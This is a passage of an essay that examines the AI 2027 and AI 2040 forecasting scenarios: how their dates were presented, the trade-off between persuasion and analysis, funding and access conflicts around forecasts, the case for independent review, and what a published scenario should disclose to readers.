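The model's website added to the confusion by displaying a third kind of date, the result of a single run with every input at its median. Such a run need not give the median date, as Davidson's takeoff model had shown. The run also used Lifland's inputs, but reporters took its date for Kokotajlo's opinion. Besides adding the note to *AI 2027*, whose title they kept, the authors published a table in January 2026 that separated the three kinds of date. They also changed the website to display Kokotajlo's inputs first.

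A similar problem affects the events in a story. Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), host of the AXRP podcast, that a writer who always picks the most likely next event will produce a future that is too calm. If something startling has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, then in any given month it probably won't happen. But over two years the chance that it happens at least once is:

*1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52 percent*

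Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few startling events, though he noted that each one would have given critics something to attack.

### Analysis and persuasion

The features that make a scenario persuasive can also distort what people learn from it. Lifland told Filan that the group chose a story partly because readers find a story more urgent and real than an abstract argument. *AI 2027* includes a second, happier ending partly because the group feared that a single ending would make them look too confident. But Semafor's summary is that if progress continues unchecked, "Humanity doesn't make it", and it doesn't mention the happier ending.

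The research behind the scenario also influenced the plot less than readers might assume, since they will probably think the technical appendices came first. By the time the timelines and takeoff forecasts were ready, moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland says these forecasts informed the order and spacing of some milestones but mostly explained what the authors already thought.

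Kokotajlo defended the AI Futures Project's priorities in a discussion on its blog. He ranked getting the ideas right first, writing clearly and engagingly for a wide audience second, and reaching particular powerful groups "maybe third". One reader objected that someone who really expected disaster within a few years would be organising a campaign. Kokotajlo answered that his skill is prediction and that other people are better at advocacy. He felt caught between critics who accused him of panicking and others who thought he wasn't panicking enough.

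I find his order of priorities sensible. Outsiders can't observe a group's priorities directly, but they can see whether it publishes results that weaken its own case, and this group did when it moved its dates later and listed its earlier forecasts. The third priority has become more prominent since he wrote that. By autumn 2026 the group had published an international plan and proposals for American regulation, and Kokotajlo had appeared before two legislative bodies in a week. Someone who asks politicians for a slowdown weakens his own case by announcing that the danger is further away, though he may be scrupulous enough to announce it anyway.

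While working on *AI 2027*, its authors tried to write a happy ending in which the world slows down long enough to solve alignment even if it proves difficult. They gave up because they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic, which suggests that they can resist a convenient story. A year later they published *AI 2040*, which depends on a much longer slowdown. They can fairly answer that *AI 2040* is a recommendation, which may assume better decisions than a prediction does. But their earlier failure supports the columnist who called the plan a fairy tale, and it fits their own low estimate of the plan's chances.

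### Money, access and independent checks

The group cited Kokotajlo's past work at OpenAI as one basis for *AI 2027*. Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but they may also share assumptions with their old colleagues. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and have some of the same incentives, so they can all make the same mistake.

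Funding can create a similar problem. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that forecasters use to track progress, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems weren't told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Forecasts can also share a funder. Open Philanthropy published both Cotra's and Davidson's models and commissioned questions from Metaculus. If the three agree, readers shouldn't count them as three unconnected sources, although these ties don't show that Open Philanthropy's money changed anyone's numbers.

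Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. One team or person usually builds each influential model, and nobody systematically reproduces the results, looks for coding errors or tries different assumptions. The researchers recommend the kind of adversarial checking that climate and economic models receive, spread across universities, governments and civil society so that it doesn't depend on one sponsor.

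The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a good argument for reviewing forecasts before publication. Two volunteers found errors in it, but only after the scenario had reached a huge audience. Correcting the model was one reason Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. A paid reviewer with access to the code could have found the errors before publication. Journal peer review might also have helped, though readers of the group's blog disagreed about whether it suits this kind of work.

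AI companies hold the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, so a forecaster with no ties to them must forecast without it. METR, whose time horizons many forecasters use, works with AI companies to study their models. A workable arrangement might give outside reviewers access to the data without letting the companies decide what the reviewers publish.

### What a published scenario should tell its readers

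Readers should be able to find out what a scenario is for, when it was written, how likely its authors think it is, what it assumes and what would prove it wrong. The last row of the table suggests some tests for the two best-known scenarios.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To describe what the authors expected | To recommend a plan |
| Date written, and what the title's year means | April 2025; the year was the most likely one, not the median | July 2026; the year was chosen for the story |
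| Probabilities | Few for individual events | 5 to 20 percent for adoption, given in an interview |
| Main assumptions | AI greatly speeds up AI research, and companies keep racing | An American president offers the deal, and later presidents keep it |
| What would count against it | AI writes nearly all of a company's code, but its research barely speeds up | Inspectors can't find most of the chips, or China rejects an offer that serves its interests |

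Forecasters should also choose some tests that publicity about their forecast is unlikely to affect. If *AI 2027* is right about how AI research works, better coding systems should make research measurably faster whether or not politicians have read the scenario. Whether two governments race to develop AI is a worse test, because officials on both sides may have read it.
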